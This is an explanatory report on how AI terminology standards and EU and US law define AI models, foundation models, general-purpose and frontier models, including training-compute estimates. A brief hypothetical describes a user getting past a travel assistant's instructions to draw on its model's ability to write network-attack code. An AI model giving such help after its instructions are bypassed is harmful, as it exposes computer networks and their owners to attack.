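# How formal AI terminology standards define general-purpose and foundation models

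## What terminology standards do and which models are in question

A technical standard is a document that experts agree on and a recognised body publishes, so that many organisations can do something in the same way. A terminology standard defines terms and concepts for other standards to use and sets no requirements. A requirements standard states what an organisation, product or process must do or be, precisely enough that someone can check whether it conforms.

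The main terminology standard for artificial intelligence is ISO/IEC 22989, published on 19 July 2022. Its scope, which the standards catalogue Genorma (2022) reproduces, is to establish terminology and describe concepts for AI, partly for "the development of other standards". By contrast, the European standard EN 18286, from 2026, specifies requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). An auditor can check a company against those requirements, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 only allows a check of whether a text uses terms as the standard defines them.

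### The two committees

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC share a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and its secretariat is ANSI, the American standards body. SC 42 is also responsible for guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications, so those committees can adopt its vocabulary in their own standards.

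The European committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), is newer. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three organisations that the EU recognises for writing European standards, set it up in June 2021, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. JTC 21 writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as well as some unrelated to the law. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development.

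National standards bodies send experts to both committees and cast the votes. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, note that JTC 21's experts are not paid by CEN and CENELEC and are not allowed to reveal what is in a working draft. Outsiders therefore often find no public record of why a committee dropped a definition. The secrecy has drawn complaints, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

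European standards can cite international ones or adopt them whole, and the European Commission prefers this where the international text fits the law. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The Commission said its goals and definitions did not match what the AI Act requires, and asked for a separate European standard on quality management, which became EN 18286. The case shows that differences in definitions can contribute to a decision to write a new standard.

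### Inside a term entry

A vocabulary consists of numbered term entries. Requirements standards also contain such entries, usually in their third clause. The entry for "intended use" in ISO 14971, the 2019 standard on risk management for medical devices, has all the usual parts, and the concept will matter later for AI.

| Part | In this entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3.6 | An address for other documents to cite |
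| Term | "intended use", with "intended purpose" as an accepted alternative | Ties the meaning to a word |
| Definition | The use that the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and information set out for a product, process or service | Fixes the meaning wherever the standard uses the term |
| Note to entry | Typical elements, such as the patient population and the use environment | Explains, or guides use of the term |
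| Source | ISO/IEC Guide 63:2019, 3.4 | Shows where the wording comes from |

The definition is the binding part of a terminology entry, but it takes effect only through requirements that use the term. ISO and IEC's drafting rules forbid a definition to contain a requirement. They also ask that a definition be able to replace its term in running text, so a reader can see its effect by substituting it. For example, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to document the intended use of a device. With the definition in place of the term, the manufacturer must document the use that its own specifications and instructions set out. The sentence containing "shall" creates this duty, and the definition determines what it covers.

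The drafting rules allow a note to entry to carry instructions about how to use a term, so a reader should not skip it. But a note is not a reliable way to extend a definition to a new kind of model. If the note and the definition conflict, the definition is the safer guide. When a source line ends in "modified", the committee changed the borrowed wording, and it is worth checking what changed.

The verbs used with a term matter as much as the term because they show whether a provision is binding. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Under ISO 14971, for example, the manufacturer "shall" document the intended use, and that description "should" take into account factors such as the patient population. A manufacturer that doesn't document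 the intended use fails to conform to the standard, but one that documents it without considering the patient population has only disregarded a recommendation.

Bisconti and Galisai add that drafters also label every clause as normative or informative. Normative text is part of what the standard prescribes, while informative text is there to help. References can also be normative, which means that the content of the cited document becomes part of the standard's own requirements. A standard usually adopts a vocabulary this way by opening its terms clause with a statement that the terms and definitions in, for example, ISO/IEC 22989 apply. The words in its "shall" sentences then have the meanings that ISO/IEC 22989 gives them. Listing a document in the bibliography does not have this effect.

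The date on a reference also determines which definitions apply. If a standard cites "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", only that edition applies, but if it cites "ISO/IEC 22989" with no year, the latest edition applies, including any amendments. An undated reference can therefore bring a new definition into an existing requirements standard without anyone revising that standard.

### From draft to publication

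Many of the texts readers will find are drafts, and a draft's label shows how settled its wording is. The ISO/IEC Directives, in a copy hosted by the software project Metanorma, name the main documents in order: new work item proposal, committee draft, enquiry draft and final draft International Standard. A committee draft goes to committee members for comment, and its definitions can still change completely. The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a ballot, after which large changes are rarer. Catalogues mark each stage with a numeric code, and 60.60 means the standard has been published.

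Pouget and colleagues count six steps for a European standard that supports a law:

1. The Commission requests the standard.
2. The committee drafts it.
3. National bodies vote and comment on the complete draft, in a step called the enquiry.
4. They take a formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish.
6. The Commission assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. The cover of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), carries the word "draft", the date May 2026 and a note that it is with CEN members for enquiry. Catalogue pages can be out of date, so it helps to compare two. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as unpublished, with its vote closed in June 2026, though CEN-CENELEC had announced publication by the end of July.

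Pouget and colleagues report that a working group sometimes settles a dispute by leaving out whatever has proved too controversial. A missing definition may therefore result from a deadlock, and does not by itself show that the experts thought the concept useless. An omission may also go uncorrected because of a temporary measure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) explains that a JTC 21 standard can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so the standard may be published without a term even if a national body notices at enquiry that it is missing.

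### What gets checked, and what the law makes of it

The object of conformity assessment is the thing that requirements apply to and that someone checks against them. For EN 18286, that object is a company's quality management system, not an AI model. Vocabulary matters here because requirements must name what they apply to. If drafters have a settled term for "AI system" but none for some class of model, requirements are easier to write for the system.

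A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. EN 18286, for example, was written in response to one of ten requests that the Commission made for the AI Act. Others cover risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, which are used for purposes that the Act treats as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting job applicants.

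Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the law presumes that whoever follows it meets the matching legal requirements. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts a company's compliance. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that a Commission implementing decision gave EN 18286 this status on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A hiring-tool provider that follows EN 18286 can now rely on the presumption for the Act's quality management duties, but not for its data or logging, because the presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers. The European Commission states this limit in its request, which refers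 to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

Each harmonised standard has a Z annex that maps its clauses to articles of the law. Bisconti and Galisai call this mapping a contract, and warn that a vague one weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely. They describe independent consultants checking the mapping, but for the AI Act the Commission chose to do the review with its own staff. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

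JTC 21 missed the first deadline for the AI Act standards, 30 April 2025. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, give "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the amendment. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of the key terms in its AI Act standards. According to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*, the overview is informative and gives no presumption of conformity, so it will not fill any gap in the requirements.

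### One model, many products

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system includes the model, its interface, other software and often several other models. For a long time the distinction made little practical difference, because a company that wanted to detect card fraud trained a model for that task and put it in a fraud detection product. Large language models made the distinction more important, because the same trained model can now be used in a customer service chatbot, a programming assistant and a tool that summarises medical notes, and three unrelated companies may sell those products.

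In August 2021, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined it as a model that is trained on broad data, generally with the data supplying its own training signal (predicting the next word of a text, for instance), and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these models are unfinished and that others still have to build on them. They also pointed out that a defect in a foundation model passes to everything people build from it. ISO/IEC 22989 appeared eleven months after the paper.

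EU law still uses the rejected name, "general-purpose AI model," for a legal category. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. In ordinary use, people apply the phrase more loosely, to almost any model that does more than one thing.

"Frontier model" is looser still. It means a model among the most capable of its time, so a model can stop being one when a competitor releases something better. The term spread through policy writing in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that year by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, used it for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This use adds a danger criterion that "most capable" does not imply. Some US state laws avoid both problems by using training compute, the number of arithmetic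 operations used to train the model.

These terms matter for standards because some risks arise from what a model is able to do, whatever use its provider intends. These are called capability-dependent risks. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a large language model that can also write working code to break into computer networks. The assistant's intended purpose, meaning the use the company has in mind for it, is to find flights, which carries modest risks. No one could infer the model's hacking ability from that purpose. But a user who gets past the assistant's instructions may still be able to use it, and so may anyone with access to the same model through another product. By contrast, when a hiring tool turns down qualified applicants, the harm comes from the job the provider gave the tool.

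According to the Parliament's briefing, the AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The harmonised standards so far cover only AI systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has instead endorsed a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. Pouget and colleagues note that the Commission may request standards for other parts of the Act in future. Any standards for general-purpose models will need terms to describe them.

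Do the existing vocabularies, especially ISO/IEC 22989, distinguish foundation, general-purpose or frontier models from AI models and systems in general? If not, what can later standards still require of such models and the companies that make them?

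## What ISO/IEC 22989 defines, and what its generative AI amendment adds

The current edition of ISO/IEC 22989 has no term entry for a foundation model, a large language model or an AI model. SC 42 has drafted an amendment that would add all three. The draft distinguishes foundation models from other models by the range of tasks they can do. None of its new entries singles out the most capable models or connects a model's risks to its abilities.

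### The 2022 edition

The published text is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Clause 3 contains the term entries, in seven groups from general AI terms to computer vision, and later clauses explain concepts in ordinary prose. A standard that adopts the "terms and definitions" of ISO/IEC 22989 adopts clause 3, so that is the first place to look for a category. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC adopted the text in June 2023 "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023).

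The central entry is "AI system" (3.1.4), an "engineered system" that produces outputs such as forecasts, content or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition sets no level of ability, so it covers both a spam filter and a chatbot that runs on the most capable model of the year. It also describes a system by the objectives people set for it, so an ability that nobody asked for, such as the travel assistant's skill at breaking into networks, does not affect whether something is an AI system.

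"Model" (3.1.23) means a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data". A weather model, for example, represents the atmosphere. According to its source line, the definition comes from ISO/IEC 18023-1, a 2006 standard for exchanging descriptions of simulated environments, and SC 42 added "or data" at the end. The wording is older than that standard, since SEBoK's *Model (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work on systems engineering, attributes nearly the same sentence to the US Department of Defense in 1998. The vocabulary's basic definition of a model therefore comes from simulation, and it contains nothing about training, parameters, inputs or outputs.

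None of the 35 entries in clause 3.1 is for "AI model". A note to the entry for "dataset" mentions validating or testing "an AI model (3.1.23)", but 3.1.23 is the entry for "model". The machine learning group has an entry for a narrower term, "machine learning model" (3.3.7). Someone drafting a requirement from the published text has defined terms for AI systems, models of any kind and machine learning models, but not for a model that many different products share.

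The 2022 edition does have a term for breadth, "general AI" (3.1.14), but it refers to a type of system, one that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". The entry accepts "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" as alternatives, though a note states that AGI is often used in a stronger sense, for a system that can do every task a human can. Clause 5.2, "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI", gives the background. The older terms, strong and weak AI, come from philosophy and concern whether a machine understands anything, while general and narrow AI concern the range of its tasks, which is easier to check.

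General AI already exists by the weaker definition. A chat assistant that drafts letters, translates, writes working code and answers questions about photographs covers a broad range of tasks, and hundreds of millions of people evidently find its performance satisfactory. A standard that used the term would therefore cover many ordinary products, although readers who know only the stronger sense of AGI would think it covered none. This is a good reason for drafters to avoid the term.

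"Narrow AI" (3.1.24) is a type of AI system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem". The travel assistant is narrow AI by this definition because its maker built it to find flights, although the same model could also run a general assistant for another company. Neither entry classifies the model, so the 2022 vocabulary gives no way to say that a narrow system can contain a very broad model, which is the fact that matters for risks that depend on capability.

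### Where the definitions came from

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced the history of the terms "AI model" and "AI system" in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of either term or a synonym. After they removed duplicates and papers about particular applications, 896 remained, of which 37 passed screening. They also manually searched regulations, standards and policy documents published up to October 2025, including key texts from the EU, the United States and China, and gathered more than 80 definitions.

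Across both searches, Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models. The ratio is rough because a definition found in both searches counts twice. ISO/IEC 22989 has a similar imbalance, with a full entry for the AI system and none for the AI model. Sun and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a long habit in AI governance of discussing systems, and point out that it became a practical problem once laws began to give model providers and system providers different duties.

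They conclude that most official definitions go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose 2019 work on AI principles drew on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The OECD's 2019 definition of "AI system" describes a machine-based system that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions "for a given set of Objectives". ISO/IEC 22989's definition ends with the same phrase, with "human-defined" added. But the ISO/IEC entry has no source line, so the claim that it derives from the OECD's rests on the similar wording.

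Sun and colleagues note that ISO took its definition of "model" from its own earlier standards rather than from the OECD, whose 2019 work it cites in an annex comparing two accounts of the AI life cycle. In 2024 the OECD in turn quoted the ISO/IEC definition of "model" in a memorandum on its revised definition of an AI system, next to several others that do not agree with it.

The disagreement comes from a change in what people mean by "model". In the older sense, a model represents part of the world, and another component uses it to decide what to do. In the newer sense, the model itself does the reasoning. Sun and colleagues show that the OECD moved from the older sense to the newer one. Its 2022 text describes AI models as representations of a system's environment, while its 2024 text describes an AI model as a core component that makes inferences. The ISO/IEC definition kept the older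 sense.

A large language model fits that definition awkwardly. It is first trained to predict the text in a dataset, so it represents that dataset, which the definition allows because SC 42 added the words "or data". Developers then train it further to be a useful assistant, which makes it a worse representation of the dataset. For example, it produces less offensive text than the dataset contains. Sun and colleagues suggest that the result is, at best, an imprecise model of a perfect assistant.

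An auditor is unlikely to accept that a large language model is not a model, so the mismatch probably has little effect on what the standard covers. It matters more for drafting. Committees usually define a special class of models by adding a distinguishing feature to the general definition, and "representation" is a poor starting point if that feature is what the model can do.

### What the draft amendment adds

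SC 42's draft amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), titled "Generative AI", contains 17 new term entries and several explanatory passages. Most entries are for techniques, such as diffusion models, which produce images by learning to remove noise, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up existing material before it answers. Four are relevant to classifying a model or the system around it: "AI model", "generative AI system", "large language model" and "foundation model".

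An "AI model" (3.1.36) is a "model (3.1.23) used in an AI system (3.1.4)". This definition fills a gap in the 2022 edition by combining two existing terms, and it leaves the definition of "model" unchanged. Taken literally, it has odd results. A street map in a route planner is an AI model, because it is a logical representation of an entity and an AI system uses it. A language model that has finished training but is not yet part of any product may not be an AI model.

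The problem with the unused model mostly disappears once testing starts. A developer can hardly test a language model without software that feeds it text and collects the answers, and the model and that software together arguably make an AI system. But some requirements have to apply before testing. A duty to protect a newly trained model from theft, for instance, would depend on a broad reading of "used". The same model file could also gain or lose its status as an AI model without changing.

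A "generative AI system" (3.1.38) is an AI system based on "techniques and models that aim to generate new content". One note gives text, audio, code, video and images as examples, and another includes new ways of expressing existing information, so a system that answers questions from a manual qualifies. Because the definition depends on the kind of output, even a small neural network that only produces pictures of faces is part of a generative AI system. The 2022 definition of "AI system" already lists "content" as a possible output, so the new entry names a subset of the systems that definition already covered.

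A "large language model" (3.3.20) is a machine learning model that "encodes the functioning of natural language", has "a large number of parameters" (the numbers that training adjusts) and helps with a variety of language tasks. This is the only new entry that refers to a model's size. A note adds that training such a model can require "significant compute", but the amendment gives no figure for either phrase. The reference to size applies only to language models, so it doesn't distinguish large foundation models from small ones.

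ISO/IEC defines large language models in terms of "machine learning model" and foundation models in terms of "AI model", and does not relate the two definitions to each other. Most large language models clearly do enough different things to count as foundation models, but readers have to infer this.

The ballot text also contains errors, and anyone who relies on it should check its entry numbers. A note to the foundation model entry cites self-supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labels derived from the data itself, as 3.3.20. That entry is actually "large language model", and self-supervised machine learning is 3.3.22. Read literally, the note describes large language models as a method for building foundation models. The new entries in that group are in alphabetical order, so someone probably added two of them late and didn't update the reference.

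"Transformer", the kind of neural network behind most current language models, has two entries. The first (3.4.12) requires self-attention, which weighs how strongly the elements of a sequence relate to each other. The second (3.4.13) also requires both an encoder and a decoder. Many large language models have only a decoder, so they meet only the first definition. A standard that used the term would have to cite the entry number to make clear which definition it meant.

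### The foundation model entry, phrase by phrase

The definition of "foundation model" (3.3.19) is short enough to take apart completely.

| Phrase | What it takes in | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "AI model" | A model in use in an AI system | The status of a finished model that no system uses yet |
| "that can be used for" | Tasks the model can do as it stands, for example when a user types an instruction | How well it must do them |
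| "or readily adapted to" | Tasks it can do after some further work | How much work is too much |
| "a wide range of tasks" | Models with many uses | How many, and what counts as one task |
| "in one or more domains" | Models confined to a single field | Where one domain ends and another begins |

The wording resembles the 2021 Stanford definition by Bommasani and colleagues but drops its requirement that the model be trained on broad data. SC 42 moved training into a note, which describes supervised or self-supervised learning on a large amount of data as a "typical way" to build such a model. Under the draft, a model qualifies based on what people can do with it, regardless of how its developer made it. This should help the definition last, since training methods change faster than the reasons for caring about foundation models.

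It also means that the entry defines a foundation model by what it can do. The travel company's model is still a foundation model even if the company intends to use it only to find flights, because the model can do many other things. In that respect, the draft comes closer to capability-dependent risk than anything in the 2022 edition, where the nearest term, "narrow AI", is defined by what a system focuses on.

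But the ability in question is performing a wide range of tasks, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and its largest version had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Developers adapted it to sort reviews, pick out names in documents and find the answer to a question in a passage of text. That is a wide range of tasks in one domain, so BERT is a foundation model. A model that can write working attack code is also a foundation model. A requirement for "foundation models" would apply to both unless its drafters added another condition.

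The phrase "in one or more domains" makes the definition even easier to meet. A model trained only on protein sequences can qualify if biologists use it for enough different tasks. This is useful to someone worried about biological weapons, because the dangerous model might be a specialised one, which a definition requiring generality across fields could miss. However, a great many harmless scientific models also qualify. Clause 3.1 has no entry for "domain", so it does not settle whether biology is one domain or several.

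The 2022 edition defines a task as an "action required to achieve a specific goal" (3.1.35), which makes "a wide range" of tasks harder to judge. Its examples include classification, ranking, clustering and translation. A retailer's model that classifies products, ranks them and groups similar ones performs three of these tasks, yet few people would call it a foundation model. The examples also differ in size, since translation is a far larger undertaking than clustering. Two assessors could disagree about the same model's range only because they divided its work into tasks differently.

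The draft's definition of a foundation model contains no standard of performance. The model only has to be usable or adaptable, whereas general AI has to reach a "satisfactory level of performance". A developer could argue that a model "can be used" for most tasks even if nobody would want to use it for them. "Used for" probably implies some minimum competence, but the draft does not state one, nor does it set an upper threshold separating ordinary foundation models from exceptional ones.

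According to a second note, foundation models can be part of applications that "do not necessarily involve generative AI". For example, a factory might use a foundation model for image recognition to find faulty parts. Requirements written for generative AI systems may therefore not cover all foundation models. Conversely, the small network that produces faces is generative AI but not a foundation model.

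### Capability, alignment and risk

None of the amendment's 17 new entries contains "general-purpose", "frontier", "capability" or "risk", so "systemic risk", the AI Act's phrase for the dangers of the most capable models, is also absent. In clause 3.1 of the 2022 edition, "capability" occurs once, in a note explaining that "knowledge" in an AI system does not imply a cognitive capability.

The amendment's explanatory text does cover some dangers. The catalogue summary of ISO/IEC's draft lists hallucination, where a model produces content with no basis in its sources, and attacks that get around a system's safeguards. These problems affect weak generative systems as well as strong ones. For example, a chatbot can invent a refund policy even if its model is too weak to help someone attack a power grid.

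SC 42 also proposes to add two sentences on alignment to clause 5.18, which covers AI's impact on society. They describe AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with "the values and expectations of humans and human-centric objectives". Safety alignment is the part that builds safeguards into the system and its use.

Many safety researchers use "alignment" to describe whether a model's goals and behaviour are what its developers intended, including in situations they did not foresee. The draft applies the term to the system and its use, so a company could meet its description with filters and terms of service around a model whose own tendencies nobody had examined. The description also omits any suggestion that alignment becomes more important or more difficult as models become more capable. It is explanatory text outside clause 3, so a standard that adopts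 the terms and definitions of ISO/IEC 22989 would not adopt it.

### Whether the entry should have gone further

The definition is defensible as it stands. Sun and colleagues summarise the main rule of ISO 704, ISO's standard on how to write definitions, as naming the broader category and then adding only the features that distinguish the concept from its neighbours. Risk does not work well as such a feature because the danger a model poses depends partly on who has access to it and what safeguards surround it. A model is still a foundation model after its developer adds a filter. A threshold for training compute or test scores would also date quickly, and SC 42 could struggle to keep it current, since it has taken years over a single amendment.

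A requirements standard can supply the missing condition itself. Its drafters could take the term "foundation model" from ISO/IEC 22989 and apply a requirement only to foundation models trained with more than a stated amount of compute, or to those that pass a stated test of hacking ability. For that purpose, the new entry improves on the 2022 edition, under which the drafters would have to define the whole class themselves.

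But each committee would then have to choose its own condition, so two standards could both regulate highly capable foundation models and mean different models. A shared vocabulary is meant to prevent this. Vagueness alone does not explain the omission, since SC 42 defined a large language model by "a large number of parameters". It could have described a subclass of unusually capable foundation models just as loosely, in a separate entry or a note, and left others to set the figures.

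The amendment's title suggests a simpler explanation. The project was to add vocabulary for generative AI, and frontier models are a different subject. That would account for the long list of techniques and the absence of anything on dangerous capabilities. The explanation would be incomplete, because the committee included foundation models while noting that they need not involve generative AI. Either way, the omission is weak evidence of what SC 42's experts think about the risks of capable models.

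On balance, the missing subclass matters less than the weakness of the terms it would depend on. A later standard can add a threshold in one sentence, but fixing "AI model" would be harder because that definition is unclear about models not yet in use, and so is every entry that builds on it. This matters because developers have the most freedom to test a model or hold it back before it is in use.

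### Timetable and planned additions

The amendment is expected almost five months late. In Seoul in April 2024, SC 42 extended the project to 36 months, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The targets were a committee draft by 26 October 2025 and publication on 26 October 2026. The project was ahead of schedule when the enquiry ballot, a later stage than the committee draft, opened on 25 August 2025. The ballot closed on 17 November, and the European catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), now gives a forecast publication date of 17 March 2027.

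In June 2026 ISO still listed the amendment as under development. ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025) gives the same forecast date for a companion amendment on generative AI. That amendment would change ISO/IEC 23053, which the draft cites for more on self-supervised learning.

The ballot text is the latest public wording, and SC 42 can still change it in response to national bodies' comments. Under the notice on its cover, nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication. A drafter who wants the foundation model definition now can copy it into a new standard's terms clause, but should expect the final version to differ, at least in its numbering. Once published, the new entries will apply only to standards that cite ISO/IEC 22989 without a year.

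Slovenia's standards body reissued the vocabulary in July 2026 as SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2026. The reissue does not include the amendment, despite its date. Its text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), is the 2022 standard with a December 2025 correction, which ISO lists under the French version. The quickest way to check whether a copy includes the amendment is to look in the table of contents for clauses 5.20 to 5.24, which the amendment adds. In the Slovenian reissue, clause 5 ends at 5.19.

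ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has also considered a second part of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989-2, for healthcare. At its Seoul meeting, the committee asked for a twelve-week ballot on whether to start the project, with Eric Sutherland of the OECD as editor. A healthcare vocabulary would be poorly suited to defining a class of models that every sector uses.

A second amendment to the main vocabulary is the more likely place for a definition of general-purpose or frontier models. SC 42 registered it on 26 October 2025, three weeks before voting on the first amendment closed, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*. The German catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, assigns the work to SC 42's working group on foundational standards. Neither entry states the amendment's subject, so drafters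 have no basis yet to expect such a definition from it.

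## Testing a model against the legal definitions

The EU's AI Act has a category for models with broad abilities, called general-purpose AI models, and a narrower one for the most capable of them. California and New York both define a "frontier model" by its training compute. SC 42's ISO/IEC draft leaves out these distinctions, and its "foundation model" doesn't match any of the legal categories. Most large language models on the market are both foundation models under the draft and general-purpose AI models under the Act, but a small model, or one confined to a single science, can be a foundation model without being a general-purpose AI model.

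### General-purpose AI models in EU law

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that this wording gives providers no specific criteria for checking a model.

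The EU definition is stricter than the one in the ISO/IEC draft. Under the draft, a foundation model only has to be usable for many tasks, or readily adaptable to them, and those tasks may all be in one domain. Under the EU definition, a general-purpose AI model must perform its tasks competently, apparently without further adaptation, and must have "significant generality". The Act defines neither that term nor "AI model", and Sun and colleagues cite general-purpose AI models as an example of regulators defining a subtype without clearly defining the base term.

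Under its guidelines, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs) and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which the Commission considers a wider range of abilities than any other type of output provides. It included image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

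The consultation draft had a threshold of 10^22 and no test of outputs, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the threshold after concluding that several of the models used to set the lower figure were research projects by academic groups and non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^23 in July 2026.

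A model can meet the Commission's compute and output criteria without being a general-purpose AI model. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. It generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. A chess or weather model fails the output test regardless of compute, and its narrow range of tasks confirms that it is not general-purpose.

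The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

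training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four more are used to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Three cases show the range of results. The second and third have roughly the dimensions Meta reported for two of its Llama models in 2024.

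- 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP
- 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The first model's training compute is about one-seventeenth of the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold. To reach the threshold, a developer would have to train the same model on roughly 17 trillion tokens. This seems to conflict with recital 98 of the Act, which suggests that a model with a billion parameters and "a large amount of data" should count as general-purpose. The Commission responds that developers now typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model of that size.

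Its annex shows that model size and training compute are only loosely related. Of the eight unnamed models it lists, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion training tokens. Another, with 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the recital's parameter count instead would reverse the two classifications.

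The formula assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the active number is the one to multiply. For other designs, a developer can work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

One image generator in the annex took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, its training compute was 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so this model could be above or below the threshold. The 8 billion and 405 billion parameter models are far enough from the thresholds that such an error would not change their classification.

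The computation that counts depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which identifies the most capable models, the provider must generally include all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. Evaluations and failed experiments don't count.

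In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "parent" model, whose training also doesn't count toward the small model's total. This gap is significant because the small model can acquire much of its parent's ability while its total stays low.

### The most capable models

The AI Act's narrower category depends on two linked definitions. "High-impact capabilities" match or exceed "those recorded in the most advanced models". A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to, for example, public health or security. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models. The definition of systemic risk does not mention what the provider intends the model to do.

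The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as amended to July 2026, sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is by Commission designation, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model below the threshold can therefore still be classified. According to Mishcon de Reya, the criteria for designation include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the types of input and output. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

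A model's classification determines its provider's legal obligations. All providers of general-purpose AI models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

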